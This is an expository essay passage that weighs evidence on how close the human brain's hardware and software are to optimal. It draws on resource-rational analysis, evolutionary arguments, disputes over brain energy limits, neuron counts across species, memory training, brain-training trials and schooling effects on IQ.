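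Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths turned this kind of defence into a general method, resource-rational analysis, which they set out in 2020. They ask which strategy would be best for a mind that has to pay for its own thinking. In symbols, the best strategy h maximises

E[benefit of the result of h] − E[cost of running h]

where E means the average over the situations the mind encounters, and h can be any strategy that the brain is able to carry out. Researchers work out the best strategy for a given task, compare it with what people do, and revise their assumptions about the brain's limits if the two don't match.

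Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to stay too close to whatever number they started from. Suppose that a first guess is 32 units away from the truth, that each step of thought halves the error, that each unit of error costs a penny and that each step costs 3p. The first three steps save 16p, 8p and 4p. The fourth would save only 2p, so a rational thinker stops while the estimate is still 4 units off, on the side of the first guess. If steps cost 5p each, a rational thinker stops at 8 units. The remaining error looks like a bias, but removing it would cost more than it would save. In experiments that Lieder, Griffiths and two colleagues published in 2018, people did adjust their estimates more when errors were more expensive, and less when time was more expensive.

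If this account is right for most biases, those biases are weak evidence about how good the brain's software is. But researchers using this method search only among strategies that the brain can already carry out, and they choose how much time or effort to assign to each step. With enough freedom in that choice, they could make almost any behaviour look optimal, so experiments that vary the time or effort directly are more convincing than explanations after the fact. The method also can't show whether a different set of basic steps would be better. A clerk who uses Roman numerals may be using them as cleverly as anyone could, but would still gain a great deal from switching to Arabic numerals.

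The account also implies that some biases arise because thinking is slow and takes effort. Faster hardware would reduce these without any change to the software. Only the biases that would remain if thinking were fast and easy are evidence that the software could be better, and nobody has a good estimate of how many there are.

Cannell doubts that biases matter much. He points out that they did not stop programmers such as John Carmack, who wrote the software behind several famous video games, from quickly finding nearly everything that each new generation of hardware could do. He adds that AI systems trained on human writing also reproduce human biases. That seems to be weak evidence either way, because a network that copies human writing would pick up the biases whether they came from good shortcuts or bad design. Yudkowsky concedes that no single study shows the mind is badly designed,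 and says the impression that it is comes from long familiarity with many results. I would not put much weight on that impression, because the resource-rational account offers another explanation for much of the same literature.

### What evolution could find

Cannell thinks evolution is a very good designer. It has been testing neural circuits for hundreds of millions of years and has reached similar general solutions in distantly related animals. AI researchers have since arrived at the same kind of solution, large neural networks that learn approximate statistical rules from experience. He argues that if a dramatically better approach existed, evolution or AI researchers would probably have found it.

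The searches were not independent, though. Artificial neural networks began as simplified models of neurons, so their success shows that the brain's general approach works well, but is weaker evidence about what else might work. Distantly related animals also have brains made of the same kind of cell, which evolved through the same process of small random mutations, so evolution could easily have missed the same better designs in each of them.

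Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, offer a way to judge such claims case by case. Writing about drugs and other technologies for enhancing people, they ask of any proposed improvement, "why have we not already evolved to be that way?" They call this question the evolutionary optimality challenge. They think a proposal deserves suspicion until someone can answer it, and they describe three kinds of good answer.

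One reason the brain's software may not be close to the best possible is that the trade-offs have changed since it evolved. The brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy, and about 60% in newborns. An ancestor whose brain used more energy might have starved, whereas most people in rich countries could easily eat a little more. The birth canal also limited the size of a baby's head, and caesarean sections have relaxed that limit. Mental demands have changed too. A hunter-gatherer who concentrated so hard that they missed a predator would not have lived long, so evolution may have left people too easily distracted for office work. Reading is only a few thousand years old, which is too recent for evolution to have adapted the brain to it much.

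Another answer is that people want things that evolution did not select for. Greater mathematical ability might make someone's life better without giving them more children. Bostrom and Sandberg warn that anyone who proposes to raise mathematical ability should be able to say how it would have reduced reproductive success, and judge that drawback acceptable. If the proposer can't think of any such drawback, there may be a hidden one, possibly a serious illness.

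The remaining answer is that evolution could not produce the design. Cells can't make high-performance silicon chips to assist their neurons, however useful the chips would be. Evolution can also get stuck when every small change to a design makes it worse, even though a large change would make it better. For this reason, a new learning algorithm that worked only once several parts were in place would be hard to reach. Evolution may also not have had enough time. Bostrom and Sandberg calculate that a recessive mutation that raises reproductive success by 0.1% needs about 9,200 generations, or 230,000 years, to spread from one copy in 10,000 to half of the population.

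Only this last answer implies that the brain's software is poor by the standard of evolutionary fitness. The other two could be true even if the brain was almost perfect for a hunter-gatherer. All three kinds of answer still leave an AI designer room to improve on the brain, because the designer can choose the goal, the environment and the materials. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) restated the argument, again as a guide to enhancing people.

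The psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig took up the same challenge in 2011 and gave reasons to expect that improving one mental ability will usually have a drawback. Sometimes the drawback appears within the same task. For example, someone naming as many animals as they can might work through one group at a time, such as pets and then farm animals. Names come quickly at first and then more slowly, and thinking of a new group takes time. In an illustration from Hills and Hertwig, t seconds on one group yields 1 − e^(−0.6t), and switching takes 5 seconds. Spending 1 second on each group yields about 0.075 per second overall, 3 seconds yields 0.104 and 10 seconds yields 0.067. A drug that strengthened someone's focus so that they spent 10 seconds on each group instead of 3 would therefore lower their score by more than a third.

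Hills and Hertwig found this pattern in studies of drugs. In one, the stimulant modafinil helped only people with lower IQs. In another, amphetamines raised weaker performers' scores on a word puzzle and lowered stronger performers' scores.

Improving one ability can also weaken a different one. Hills and Hertwig retell the case of Solomon Shereshevskii, whose memory seemed to have no limit when the psychologist Alexander Luria studied him. Shereshevskii was bad at recognising faces because he remembered each changing expression in so much detail that he had trouble seeing what stayed the same. If evolution has already balanced two abilities, the loss in one should outweigh any further gain in the other, at least in the effect on reproductive success.

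This is good evidence that the settings evolution could easily adjust, such as how long attention lasts, are already close to a good compromise, but it doesn't tell us whether a thorough redesign could improve the mind. Hills and Hertwig say their argument does not imply that the mind is optimally designed or impossible to improve.

### The dispute over heat

Yudkowsky argued in a 2013 report that the brain's algorithms are no closer to optimal than its neurons are to the physical limits of computing. He estimated elsewhere that a synapse gives off about a million times the physical minimum of heat per operation. In a 2021 passage quoted by Cannell, he put the figure at about half a million and guessed that the brain's software is less than 1% as efficient as the theoretical maximum.

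The physical minimum is the Landauer limit that Carlsmith used, about 0.02 electronvolts (eV, a unit of energy) for each bit erased at room temperature. Cannell assumes that the brain performs about 10¹⁴ synaptic operations a second on 10 watts, half the usual figure for the whole brain. That comes to roughly 600,000 eV per operation, or 30 million times the minimum for erasing one bit.

Cannell replies that one bit is the wrong comparison, because a synapse does something like multiplying two numbers, using analog signals that need many particles to be precise. He estimates that multiplying 8-bit numbers this way takes at least about 6,000 eV. That leaves a gap of only about a factor of 100, and he argues that sending signals along the brain's wiring also unavoidably uses a lot of energy. His main post on the subject, *Brain Efficiency* (2022), examines these energy requirements in detail.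 A later post, *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency*, summarises him as claiming that the brain is close to the Pareto frontier for practical 10-watt computers.

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), by the pseudonymous writer DaemonicSigil, disputes each step of Cannell's argument. Nothing in physics requires the multiplication to be analog, and the minimum energy for a digital multiplication of 8-bit numbers is below 0.32 eV. By that standard, the brain uses about two million times more energy than necessary. Cannell also counted extra energy for storing each bit reliably, but in principle a machine can recover most of that energy when it erases the bit. Moving information requires no minimum energy either, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

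Cannell answered that he had meant conventional computers, which lose the energy of every bit they erase and every signal they send. Reversible computers, which recover that energy, may never be practical at room temperature. When another commenter complained that "near thermodynamic limits" suggests something much stronger, Cannell agreed that he should have said "limits for conventional computation". With that correction, the two sides disagree much less about the physics than they first seemed to. Their remaining disagreement is mostly about which future machines engineers could build.

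Physicists whom Open Philanthropy consulted for Carlsmith's report also differed in emphasis. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020), Riedel thought it very unlikely that the brain's computation is near Landauer's limit, and noted that some biological systems use billions of molecules to communicate about five bits. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020* (2020), Wolpert took the brain's enormous energy use as a reason to presume that evolution had strongly optimised it. Both could be right, because the brain could use about as little energy as a machine made of salty water and proteins can and still be far from Landauer's limit.

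None of this measures the brain's software. As one commenter pointed out to Cannell, rewriting a program doesn't change how much heat its hardware gives off per operation. An operation can also be efficient but unnecessary. Engineers can often delete a large share of the connections in a trained artificial network with little effect on what it does, even though every deleted connection may have been using as little energy as physics allows. So Cannell could be right about the brain's energy efficiency even if a better program needed only a hundredth of the operations. Yudkowsky could also be right that neurons waste energy, even if the program they run is excellent. His comparison between software and hardware is an analogy, so inefficiency in the brain's hardware isn't evidence that its software is inefficient.

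### From vision to general reasoning

Cannell's argument about the brain's circuits rests mainly on vision. Neurons can fire only about 100 times a second, so anything the brain does in half a second can involve at most about 50 successive steps, though billions of neurons can work at each step. People recognise objects in well under half a second. Cannell concludes that the visual system does this in close to the smallest possible number of successive steps.

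A critic in the discussion of DaemonicSigil's post replied that this shows little about general reasoning. Designing an experiment or finding the flaw in a proof takes hours, and nobody knows the smallest number of steps either task requires, so there is no ideal to compare people with, although there was one for the height of a ridge. Cannell accepted that his case for the brain's software is "softer and less quantitative" than his case for its hardware. He bases it largely on his correct prediction that AI would advance through larger brain-like networks. That record supports his view that such networks are a good design, but it can't show how much better the best design would be.

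Animals have depended on sight for about half a billion years, whereas abstract reasoning became important only very recently. This gives some reason to expect that evolution has come closer to the best possible software for vision than for reasoning. Yudkowsky's 2021 passage cites ATP synthase, the molecular machine that makes the cell's main fuel. It is over 1.5 billion years old and may be close to 100% efficient. Neurons are younger and, by his reckoning, far less efficient, and the software for general intelligence is younger still.

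But a recent ability can use much older brain circuits. Bostrom and Sandberg note that reading uses much the same circuits as speech, so people read far better than you would expect given how recently writing was invented. If reasoning likewise depends on a learning algorithm that evolution has been refining since long before humans existed, the algorithm might be good even though people apply it badly to logic puzzles. There is little evidence on this, because neuroscientists don't yet know what the algorithm is.

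The two camps also disagree less about software than they seem to. Yudkowsky guesses that the brain's software is less than 1% as efficient as the maximum, which would mean that better software could do the same work with less than a hundredth of the compute. Cannell expects some improvement, and mainly disputes the idea that an AI could suddenly find a gain of many orders of magnitude. A hundredfold gain that took researchers years to find would be consistent with both views.

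## What do evolution and brain size show about size versus design?

Human brains are nearly four times as large as chimpanzee brains, and humans can do a great deal that chimpanzees can't. If size alone explains the difference, minds improve mainly through more hardware. If the human brain also runs much better software, the returns to design may be large. Skulls preserve the size of an extinct animal's brain but not its software, so researchers have to infer how much design contributed.

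### The Jevons argument

Yudkowsky thinks most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees is in their algorithms. Natural selection can change the size of an organ quickly, so evolution would probably have produced humans much sooner if that had only required enlarging the brain of *Australopithecus*, an ape-like relative of humans that lived roughly two to four million years ago.

Yudkowsky then considers how better algorithms would affect brain size. Selection tends to direct the body's energy to wherever it adds most to reproductive success, so in a well-adapted animal an extra calorie should be about as useful in the brain as in the immune system. Suppose a mutation lets the human brain do the same thinking on 19% of the body's energy instead of 20%. If extra thinking brought little benefit, selection would shrink the brain and use the saved energy elsewhere, just as people whose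 rooms are already bright enough spend less on lighting after switching to efficient bulbs. But the brains of hominids (here meaning humans and their extinct relatives) grew. Yudkowsky concludes that better algorithms had made additional brain tissue more valuable, so growing more of it was worth the energy.

Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal.

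A simple model shows when a better design leads to a larger brain. Suppose a brain has N units of tissue, each of which produces S units of thought and costs c units of food. If B is the benefit of a given amount of thought, selection favours the size that maximises

B(S × N) − c × N

Suppose a better design doubles S. If the animal needs a fixed amount of thought and gains nothing from more, N halves. If the benefit is k times the logarithm of the amount of thought, so that each doubling adds the same benefit, the best size is k/c. This doesn't depend on S, so the brain stays the same size. If the benefit grows with the square root of the amount of thought, N doubles. So a better design enlarges the brain only if the added benefit of more thought diminishes more slowly than it does in the logarithmic case.

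This counts against the sceptical view that each further step in ability takes exponentially more work. Yudkowsky adds that getting from *Australopithecus* to humans clearly did not require a brain a hundred times larger on top of better algorithms.

In the model, however, brains can also grow without any improvement in design. Even with logarithmic benefits, the best size doubles if food becomes twice as easy to get, or if k doubles. k could double if rivals became cleverer or tools made planning more useful. The growth of hominid brains is therefore good evidence that more thinking was worth the food it required, but weaker evidence that the software improved.

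Yudkowsky concedes that one can infer very little from the argument about how much a larger brain gains if its design stays the same. The argument also combines two steps, since extra tissue has to improve thinking and better thinking has to produce more surviving children. The second step can fail, as with John von Neumann, who had one child although many colleagues considered him the cleverest person they had met. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans. This suggests that selection for size had weakened by then, but it doesn't show which step was responsible.

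Size and design also make each other more valuable. In Yudkowsky's example, paying $1 million to improve every process by 1% is a terrible investment for a $10 million company but an excellent one for a $1 billion company. Similarly, a better algorithm is worth more in a larger brain. If hominid brains grew and improved together for this reason, there may be no correct way to say how much of the gain came from hardware and how much from software.

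### A scaled-up primate brain

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel gives much more of the credit to size. She and her colleagues count a brain's cells by breaking the tissue into a uniform suspension and counting the nuclei in samples. In *The Human Brain in Numbers* (2009), she reported that the relation between brain size and number of neurons differs between groups of mammals. Rodents' neurons get bigger as their brains do, so a rodent brain with ten times as many neurons is 35 times as heavy. Primates' neurons stay about the same size, and a primate brain with ten times as many is only 11 times as heavy.

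A 1.5 kg brain would have 12 billion neurons by the rodent rule and 93 billion by the primate rule. The human brain has about 86 billion. Its cortex has 16 billion, fewer than the 25 billion expected from the primate rule. So the human brain has roughly as many cells as a monkey's brain would if it were enlarged to the same size.

This also helps explain why humans are cleverer than animals with larger brains. A capybara's brain weighs 75 g and a capuchin monkey's only 52 g, but the monkey has more than twice as many neurons. Elephants have about three times as many neurons as humans, but *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) found that 251 billion of an African elephant's 257 billion neurons are in the cerebellum, which is best known for coordinating movement. That leaves about 6 billion in the rest of the brain, far fewer than in the human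 cortex alone.

The often-repeated human figure of 86 billion neurons is uncertain. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, noted that it comes from four male brains, which are compatible with a true average of 73 to 99 billion. A later study of five women's brains found an average of 67 billion. Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defended the original figure. The dispute makes little difference here, because even the lower count is much closer to the primate rule's prediction than to the rodent rule's. The women's brains averaged 1.29 kg, for which the primate rule predicts about 81 billion neurons and the rodent rule about 11 billion.

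Herculano-Houzel's work also gives a reason to doubt Yudkowsky's premise that brains could have grown quickly if growth were enough. Her chapter in *In the Light of Evolution* (2013) estimates that a billion neurons use about 6 kilocalories a day in every rodent and primate studied. At that rate, the 86 billion neurons in a human brain use 516 kilocalories a day, about a quarter of what the body uses. An ancestor with a brain the size of an orangutan's would have needed about 60 billion more neurons to match a human, and so another 360 kilocalories a day, which an ape living on raw food would struggle to find. Great apes already spend up to eight hours a day foraging, according to Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*.

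On this account, hominid brains grew slowly because food was scarce, and cooking later provided enough extra energy from the same food to support much larger brains. In the model above, cooking lowers c. This explanation fits the fossil record about as well as Yudkowsky's does, but it depends on when people began to cook regularly, which archaeologists still dispute.

Some evidence suggests that enlarging the brain was biologically simple. *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor* attributes the human brain's size and structure mainly to one change, in which fast fetal brain growth continues into infancy. It traces that change to a few regulators of gene activity. If so, evolution could have enlarged the brain without redesigning it.

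This doesn't show that the software stayed the same, because we can learn little about the learning algorithm by counting neurons. *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* finds few qualitative differences in anatomy between human brains and those of other primates, but many differences in their cells and molecules. Any of these might have changed how the brain learns, and nobody knows which did. Herculano-Houzel herself expects the arrangement of neurons to matter as well as their number. But her finding that the human brain doesn't have an exceptional number of neurons for a primate brain of its size removes one argument for a special human design.

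### What birds add

Birds are a better test of design, because their brains have evolved separately from those of mammals for about 320 million years. They have no layered cortex like ours, and many scientists long assumed that this made complex thought impossible.

*Why birds are smart* (Güntürkün, Pusch and Rose, 2024) reviews evidence that crows, ravens and parrots match great apes across a wide range of mental tasks. Ravens will turn down a small reward to take a tool they can use to get a better reward the next day. They also did as well as chimpanzees and orangutans on a set of tests designed for primates, except on spatial tasks. Yet these birds' brains weigh 5 to 20 g, while a chimpanzee's weighs about 400 g.

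Part of the explanation is that birds have smaller and more tightly packed neurons. *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain* (2016) found that parrots and songbirds have on average twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass. A larger share of those neurons is in the pallium, the part of the forebrain that includes the cortex in mammals. But a raven still has only about 1.2 billion neurons in its pallium, while a chimpanzee has 7.4 billion, so the raven achieves similar results with about a sixth as many.

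Pigeon neurons use about a third as much energy as mammalian ones. If the same is true of ravens, the raven's pallium uses roughly an eighteenth as much energy as the chimpanzee's. The lower energy use per neuron is a hardware improvement. The sixfold difference in the number of neurons is more likely to reflect better design, but it isn't a clean measurement of design, because chimpanzees have much larger bodies to control and may have abilities that the tests don't measure. Güntürkün and colleagues also note that crows have about as many neurons in the areas linking perception to action as chimpanzees have in the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning. They admit that this comparison is unfair to chimpanzees, which have such neurons elsewhere too.

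Even among birds, the number of neurons in the pallium was the best predictor of complex behaviour across 111 species. But larger animals tend to have more neurons, which complicates such comparisons. *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* calculates that body size explains about 80% of the variation in forebrain neuron numbers among mammals, and about 90% among primates.

Evolution seems to have rarely changed the brain's basic plan. *The evolution of brain neuron numbers in amniotes* (Kverková, Marhounová and colleagues, 2022) compared reptiles, birds and mammals and found that as few as four major changes in the relation between brain size and neuron number could account for how neuron numbers evolved over more than 300 million years. Between those changes, brains mostly got larger or smaller while keeping the same relation. This fits the idea that evolution can adjust size easily,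 but the evidence is about how brains pack their cells and would not reveal a change in the learning algorithm.

### Why brains can't simply keep growing

Larger brains are harder to wire together. In primates, a cortex with more neurons has a smaller share of them sending fibres to distant areas. Herculano-Houzel estimates that a cortex with ten times as many neurons has only about seven times as many of these long-range cells. Even so, the volume of long-distance wiring grows about 13-fold, so wiring takes up a larger share of the brain.

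Signals also have further to travel in a larger brain, and they take over 100 times as long to cross an elephant's brain as a honeybee's. Thicker fibres carry signals faster, but Scientific American reports that doubling a fibre's width doubles its energy use and increases signal speed by only about 40%. If every part stayed as well connected as a brain grew, with no extra delay, the added wiring between its two halves would push them apart and cancel the benefit.

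Smaller neurons would shorten the distances, but they can't shrink much further. A neuron produces its electrical pulses by opening protein gates, and heat sometimes opens a gate by accident. A thick fibre has so many gates that a single error makes no difference. The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin and colleagues calculated that fibres become too noisy to work at a width of about 150 to 200 nanometres, because a single gate opening by accident can then set off a false signal. The brain's thinnest fibres probably already send about six false signals a second, and slightly thinner ones would send more than 100.

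These limits could have stopped human brains from growing whether or not larger minds would be cleverer. They also mean that evolution could never fully separate the effects of size from those of design. The neurobiologist Mark Changizi argues that large brains have many specialised areas mainly to cope with the wiring problem. If so, a cow's brain has a more elaborate layout than a mouse's partly because the mouse's layout would not work at that size.

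### Brain volume and test scores

People with larger brains do slightly better on intelligence tests, on average. Yudkowsky gives a correlation of about 0.3, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. In 2015, Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues combined 88 studies of more than 8,000 people and found 0.24. In 2019, two teams analyzed brain scans from UK Biobank, a large health study. Gideon Nave and colleagues found a correlation of 0.19 among about 13,600 people who took a short reasoning test, and Simon Cox and colleagues found 0.28 using a broader measure based on several tests.

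A correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and IQ means that about 6% of the variance in IQ, a measure of how widely scores are spread, is associated with differences in volume (0.24 squared is 0.0576). A brain one standard deviation larger than average predicts an IQ 0.24 standard deviations higher, or 3.6 points. A standard deviation of brain volume is roughly a tenth of the average, so a brain 25% larger than average predicts an IQ about 9 points higher.

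Even this small relation might come partly from something else, such as good childhood nutrition, which could improve both brain growth and test scores. Comparing siblings removes many such differences between families. Herculano-Houzel cited a small study from 2000 that found no significant relation within families. But James Lee and colleagues (2019), with data on about 1,000 people, found that siblings with larger brains tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.18 after correcting for measurement error. That makes it more likely that size itself has some effect.

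The other 94% of the variance cannot all be attributed to software, because brains differ in hardware features besides volume. Volume is a poor guide even to the number of neurons. In the study of five women's brains, the second-lightest brain had the most neurons and the second-heaviest had among the fewest. According to *The uniqueness of the human brain*, the number of neurons in the cortex varies by 100% or more between people. Connections also vary in speed and directness. In brain-imaging studies that Scientific American describes, people with shorter paths between brain areas had higher IQs, and people with faster, more direct communication had better working memory, the ability to keep several things in mind at once. Wiring patterns are partly software, but signal speed is clearly hardware. Test error also accounts for some of the 94%, since the same person can score differently on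 two days.

The remaining variation includes real differences in software, both in how people learn and in what they have learned, but the correlation can't show how large these are or what a much larger brain would do. If every pupil in a school has nearly the same textbook, differences between textbooks will explain almost none of the variation in marks, but taking the textbooks away could still lower everyone's marks a great deal. Human brains differ from one another in size by tens of per cent, whereas human and chimpanzee brains differ almost fourfold. Herculano-Houzel warns against applying rules from one kind of comparison to the other.

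Exceptional people show that large differences in achievement don't require large differences in brain size. As Yudkowsky observes, von Neumann did far more than twice an average person's scientific work, though his brain was nowhere near twice the average size. The cause may have been better wiring, a better learning algorithm or the education he received in a wealthy Budapest family.

### Culture and one-time gains

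A third explanation is that most of the gap in achievement between humans and chimpanzees comes from accumulated culture. The first two explanations assume that human achievements reflect the power of individual brains, but no single person could have worked out how to reach the Moon. People inherit languages, tools and methods from earlier generations, improve a few of them and pass them on, and there are far more people than chimpanzees to do this. The difference between one human brain and one chimpanzee brain could therefore be modest.

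In 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same set of tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and two-and-a-half-year-old children. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees at physical tasks, which involved space, quantities and causes, but much better at social tasks such as copying a solution that someone had shown them. One would expect this if humans' main advantage were in learning from others. But the children's brains were still developing, they could already use some language, and their testers were human. Human adults would also easily beat chimpanzees at many of the physical tasks.

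History gives the cultural explanation more support. People have had brains of about the modern size for well over 100,000 years, but for most of that time they had no farms, writing or cities, so larger brains didn't produce those later advances. Accumulated culture is also software, in the sense of learned content. Under this explanation, most of the gap therefore still comes from software, but more from what people learned than from the algorithm they learned it with.

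Yudkowsky considers the possibility that humans pulled ahead mainly by crossing a threshold after which knowledge accumulates instead of dying with its discoverer. If so, the gain can happen only once, and larger brains or better algorithms than ours might never again bring an improvement like the one that separates humans from chimpanzees.

He replies that humans may be only just past the threshold. People pass on skills slowly and incompletely, and minds that could copy them whole, as AI systems might, could accumulate knowledge much faster. But the first small ability to share knowledge might be worth more than all later improvements to it. A thousand people who keep 1% of what others learn might outdo a hundred million who keep nothing, while a hundred million who keep 1% might still outdo a thousand who keep everything. Yudkowsky answers that the printing press seems to have brought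 larger gains than speech or writing did, which would be odd if nearly all the benefit came at the start. That comparison is hard to judge because printing spread to societies that already had speech, writing and much knowledge to print.

He makes a similar point about the ability to handle abstract ideas. Some people can learn linear algebra and no chimpanzee can, which looks like another threshold. But many people fail to learn it, so humans may be only slightly past that threshold as well. Each advance, such as the steam engine, can be made only once, and Yudkowsky sees no reason why advances would run out at the human level. He is probably right that a past threshold doesn't rule out future ones. But the gap between humans and chimpanzees can't be used to measure the value of a better design, because much of it may come from knowledge built up over thousands of generations.

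Culture and biology also depend on each other. Yudkowsky's imagined critic argues that chimpanzees with a device for transferring skills between their brains would probably still not understand linear algebra, even after a million years. A human child with nobody to learn from would not discover it either, despite having three times as many neurons as a chimpanzee.

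## Can people think better with the brain they already have?

If much of humans' mental advantage over other apes comes from culture, people should be able to think much better by learning better methods, even with the same brain. We can test this by looking at notation, memory practice and schooling. These leave the brain's hardware nearly fixed, because learning mostly changes the strengths of synapses rather than the number or speed of neurons.

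### A better way to write numbers

Arabic numerals use place value, in which a digit's value depends on its position, so the 4 in 47 stands for forty. To multiply 47 by 36, someone who knows the times table needs only four simple products: 7 × 6 = 42, 40 × 6 = 240, 7 × 30 = 210 and 40 × 30 = 1,200. They add up to 1,692.

In Roman numerals, written out in full, the same numbers are XXXXVII and XXXVI. Multiplying each of the seven symbols in the first by each of the five in the second takes 35 products. The result is twelve Cs, seven Ls, twelve Xs, four Vs and two Is. A clerk has to exchange these for larger symbols to get MDCXCII. Roman clerks avoided much of this work by moving counters on a board with columns for ones, tens and hundreds, which is another form of place value.

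Place value cuts the number of products the clerk has to work out here about ninefold, without changing the clerk's brain. But the clerk has to memorise 36 products, from 2 × 2 to 9 × 9, instead of the 21 for the Roman symbols above I.

Indian mathematicians were using decimal place value by about the seventh century, and some European merchants were still switching to it in the fifteenth. Archimedes, one of the best mathematicians who ever lived, worked without it. People with excellent brains can evidently miss a large software improvement for centuries, even one that is easy to teach to children once it is known.

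Mental arithmetic also gets faster when people change their methods. Delaney, Reder and Staszewski (1998) note in *The Strategy-Specific Nature of Improvement* that new strategies often save time by replacing several steps with a single fact recalled from memory.

### Remembering 79 digits

Psychologists have long treated short-term memory as one of the mind's basic limits. Most people who hear random digits read out at one a second can repeat only about seven in order. *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (Ericsson, Chase and Faloon, 1980) reported that one student went from 7 digits to 79 after more than 230 hours of practice.

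The student was Steve Faloon, the paper's third author. In Nautilus' *Not All Practice Makes Perfect*, Anders Ericsson recalls that Faloon was about as typical an undergraduate as the experimenters could have hoped for. They made the next list a digit longer each time he repeated one correctly and a digit shorter each time he failed.

Chase and Ericsson (1982), in *Skill and Working Memory*, describe how Faloon did it. For four days he mostly rehearsed the digits to keep them in mind. He reached only eight or nine and said he had hit his limit. On the fifth day he passed ten. He was a very good long-distance runner, and he had started to treat groups of digits as running times. For example, he remembered 3492 as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. Later he used ages for groups that could not be times, so 896 became a very old man of 89.6.

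The experimenters checked his account by choosing the digits. His span fell by about 20% on lists that he couldn't turn into running times and rose by more than 25% on lists made entirely of running times.

Codes like these were not enough by themselves. Another volunteer turned digits into dates and times of day, but she tried to hold all the codes in short-term memory and stalled at about 18 digits, or four coded groups. Faloon decided before each list how he would divide it. He put three or four digits in a group, several groups in a cluster, and eventually several clusters in a larger one, and he used this plan to recall the codes in order. He reached 82 digits, and a second runner who learned his system reached 68. According to *Mnemonic training for the acquisition of skilled digit memory*, two other young adults with average memories learned to repeat 80 to 90 digits, so the method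 doesn't depend on a rare talent.

Faloon's short-term memory itself does not seem to have grown. His groups never got much longer than four digits. When he had to recite the alphabet for 20 seconds before repeating a list, he lost only the last few digits, because he had already stored the rest in long-term memory. After more than 200 hours of practice, he could recall about eleven times as many digits as when he started, but his span for consonants had not increased at all.

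Experts in other fields show the same pattern. Chess masters can reproduce a position from a real game almost perfectly after seeing it for a few seconds, but they do no better than beginners when the pieces are placed randomly. In a 1976 experiment that Chase and Ericsson describe, the most experienced programmers recalled 18 lines of a working program but only 6 of a scrambled one. In *Expert Performance*, Ericsson and Charness (1994) conclude that practice can "circumvent basic limits on working memory capacity". "Circumvent" seems right, because the limit still applies when the material is unfamiliar.

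### Does brain training transfer?

Companies that sell brain training promise that practising a few mental exercises will improve thinking in general. Psychologists call improvement on closely related tasks "near transfer" and improvement on loosely related ones "far transfer". In one common exercise, people watch a series of items and say whether each matches the one two places earlier. Doing better when the match is three places back would be near transfer, and doing better on an IQ test would be far transfer.

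Gobet and Sala's *Cognitive training* summarises an analysis that combined 14 earlier meta-analyses, with 21,968 participants. It covered memory exercises, video games, music lessons, chess and games that involve physical exercise. Training improved performance on similar tasks (near transfer). It also seemed at first to improve performance on unrelated tasks (far transfer) slightly, by an average of 0.04 to 0.19 standard deviations. But some studies had compared trainees with people who did nothing, so the trainees may have done better because they expected to. When the analysis included only studies whose comparison group did some other activity, and corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results, the average far-transfer effects fell to between −0.03 and 0.02 standard deviations, which is at most 0.3 of an IQ point.

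Even near transfer shrinks quickly as tasks become less like the one practised. Sala and Gobet found in *Working memory training in typically developing children* that children's gains on memory tests were proportional to how closely each test resembled the exercise they had practised. In *Practice makes perfect, but to what end?*, 103 healthy older adults spent three months on either a commercial brain-training app or an alternative activity. The app users improved at every exercise in the app but at nothing else the researchers measured.

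*The Impact of Working-Memory Training on Children's Cognitive and Noncognitive Skills* (Berger, Fehr and colleagues, 2025) reports one of two notable results in favour of training. Randomly chosen children aged six and seven received memory training as part of their ordinary lessons. They later did better than untrained children at geometry, reasoning tests and controlling their impulses, and were about 16 percentage points more likely to enter the academic track of secondary school. The benefits took about a year to appear in full, as one would expect if a slightly better memory helped the children learn more from each lesson. This would be the best evidence in this literature that training can improve learning itself, but it is one trial against a great many that found nothing.

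The other result comes from ACTIVE, a trial that began in 1998 with 2,802 Americans aged 65 and over. They received either no training or up to ten sessions of training in memory, reasoning or visual speed. In *Impact of cognitive training on claims-based diagnosed dementia over 20 years*, Coe, Miller and colleagues (2026) traced 2,021 of them through insurance records. People who had speed training and then extra sessions one and three years later were diagnosed with dementia at a rate about 25% lower than the untrained group. Memory and reasoning training made no significant difference.

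In NIH's *Cognitive speed training over weeks may delay the diagnosis of dementia* (2026), the agency's director credited "simple brain training, done for just weeks", but people who did only the first few weeks of speed training had the same risk of a dementia diagnosis as those who did none. Extra sessions were open only to people who had completed at least eight of the first ten, and they may have been healthier or more diligent to begin with. Speed trainees who qualified were randomly assigned to get the extra sessions or not. Comparing those two groups is fairer and gives a 19% reduction in risk, with a margin of error that extends to no effect. Delaying dementia protects an ability that people already have, so even a solid result would be little evidence that healthy people can learn to think better.

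### Schooling and test scores

School has a better record than brain training, but its effect is hard to measure. Children who score well tend to stay in education longer, so their higher scores as adults might owe little to school. *How much does education improve intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) combined 42 datasets covering 615,812 people, all from studies that used one of three methods to address this problem.

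Some studies tested people in childhood and again after they had received different amounts of schooling, then compared those with similar early scores. On average, each additional year of education was associated with 1.2 more IQ points. Other studies used changes in compulsory schooling laws. Norway added two years of compulsory schooling in the 1960s, but municipalities made the change at different times, so young men of the same age had different amounts of schooling when they took the army's intelligence test. Each extra year raised their scores by about 3.7 points, and the average across all studies of this kind was 2.1. The remaining studies used birthday cut-offs for starting school, which put children of almost the same age in different school years, and found the largest effect, 5.2 points.

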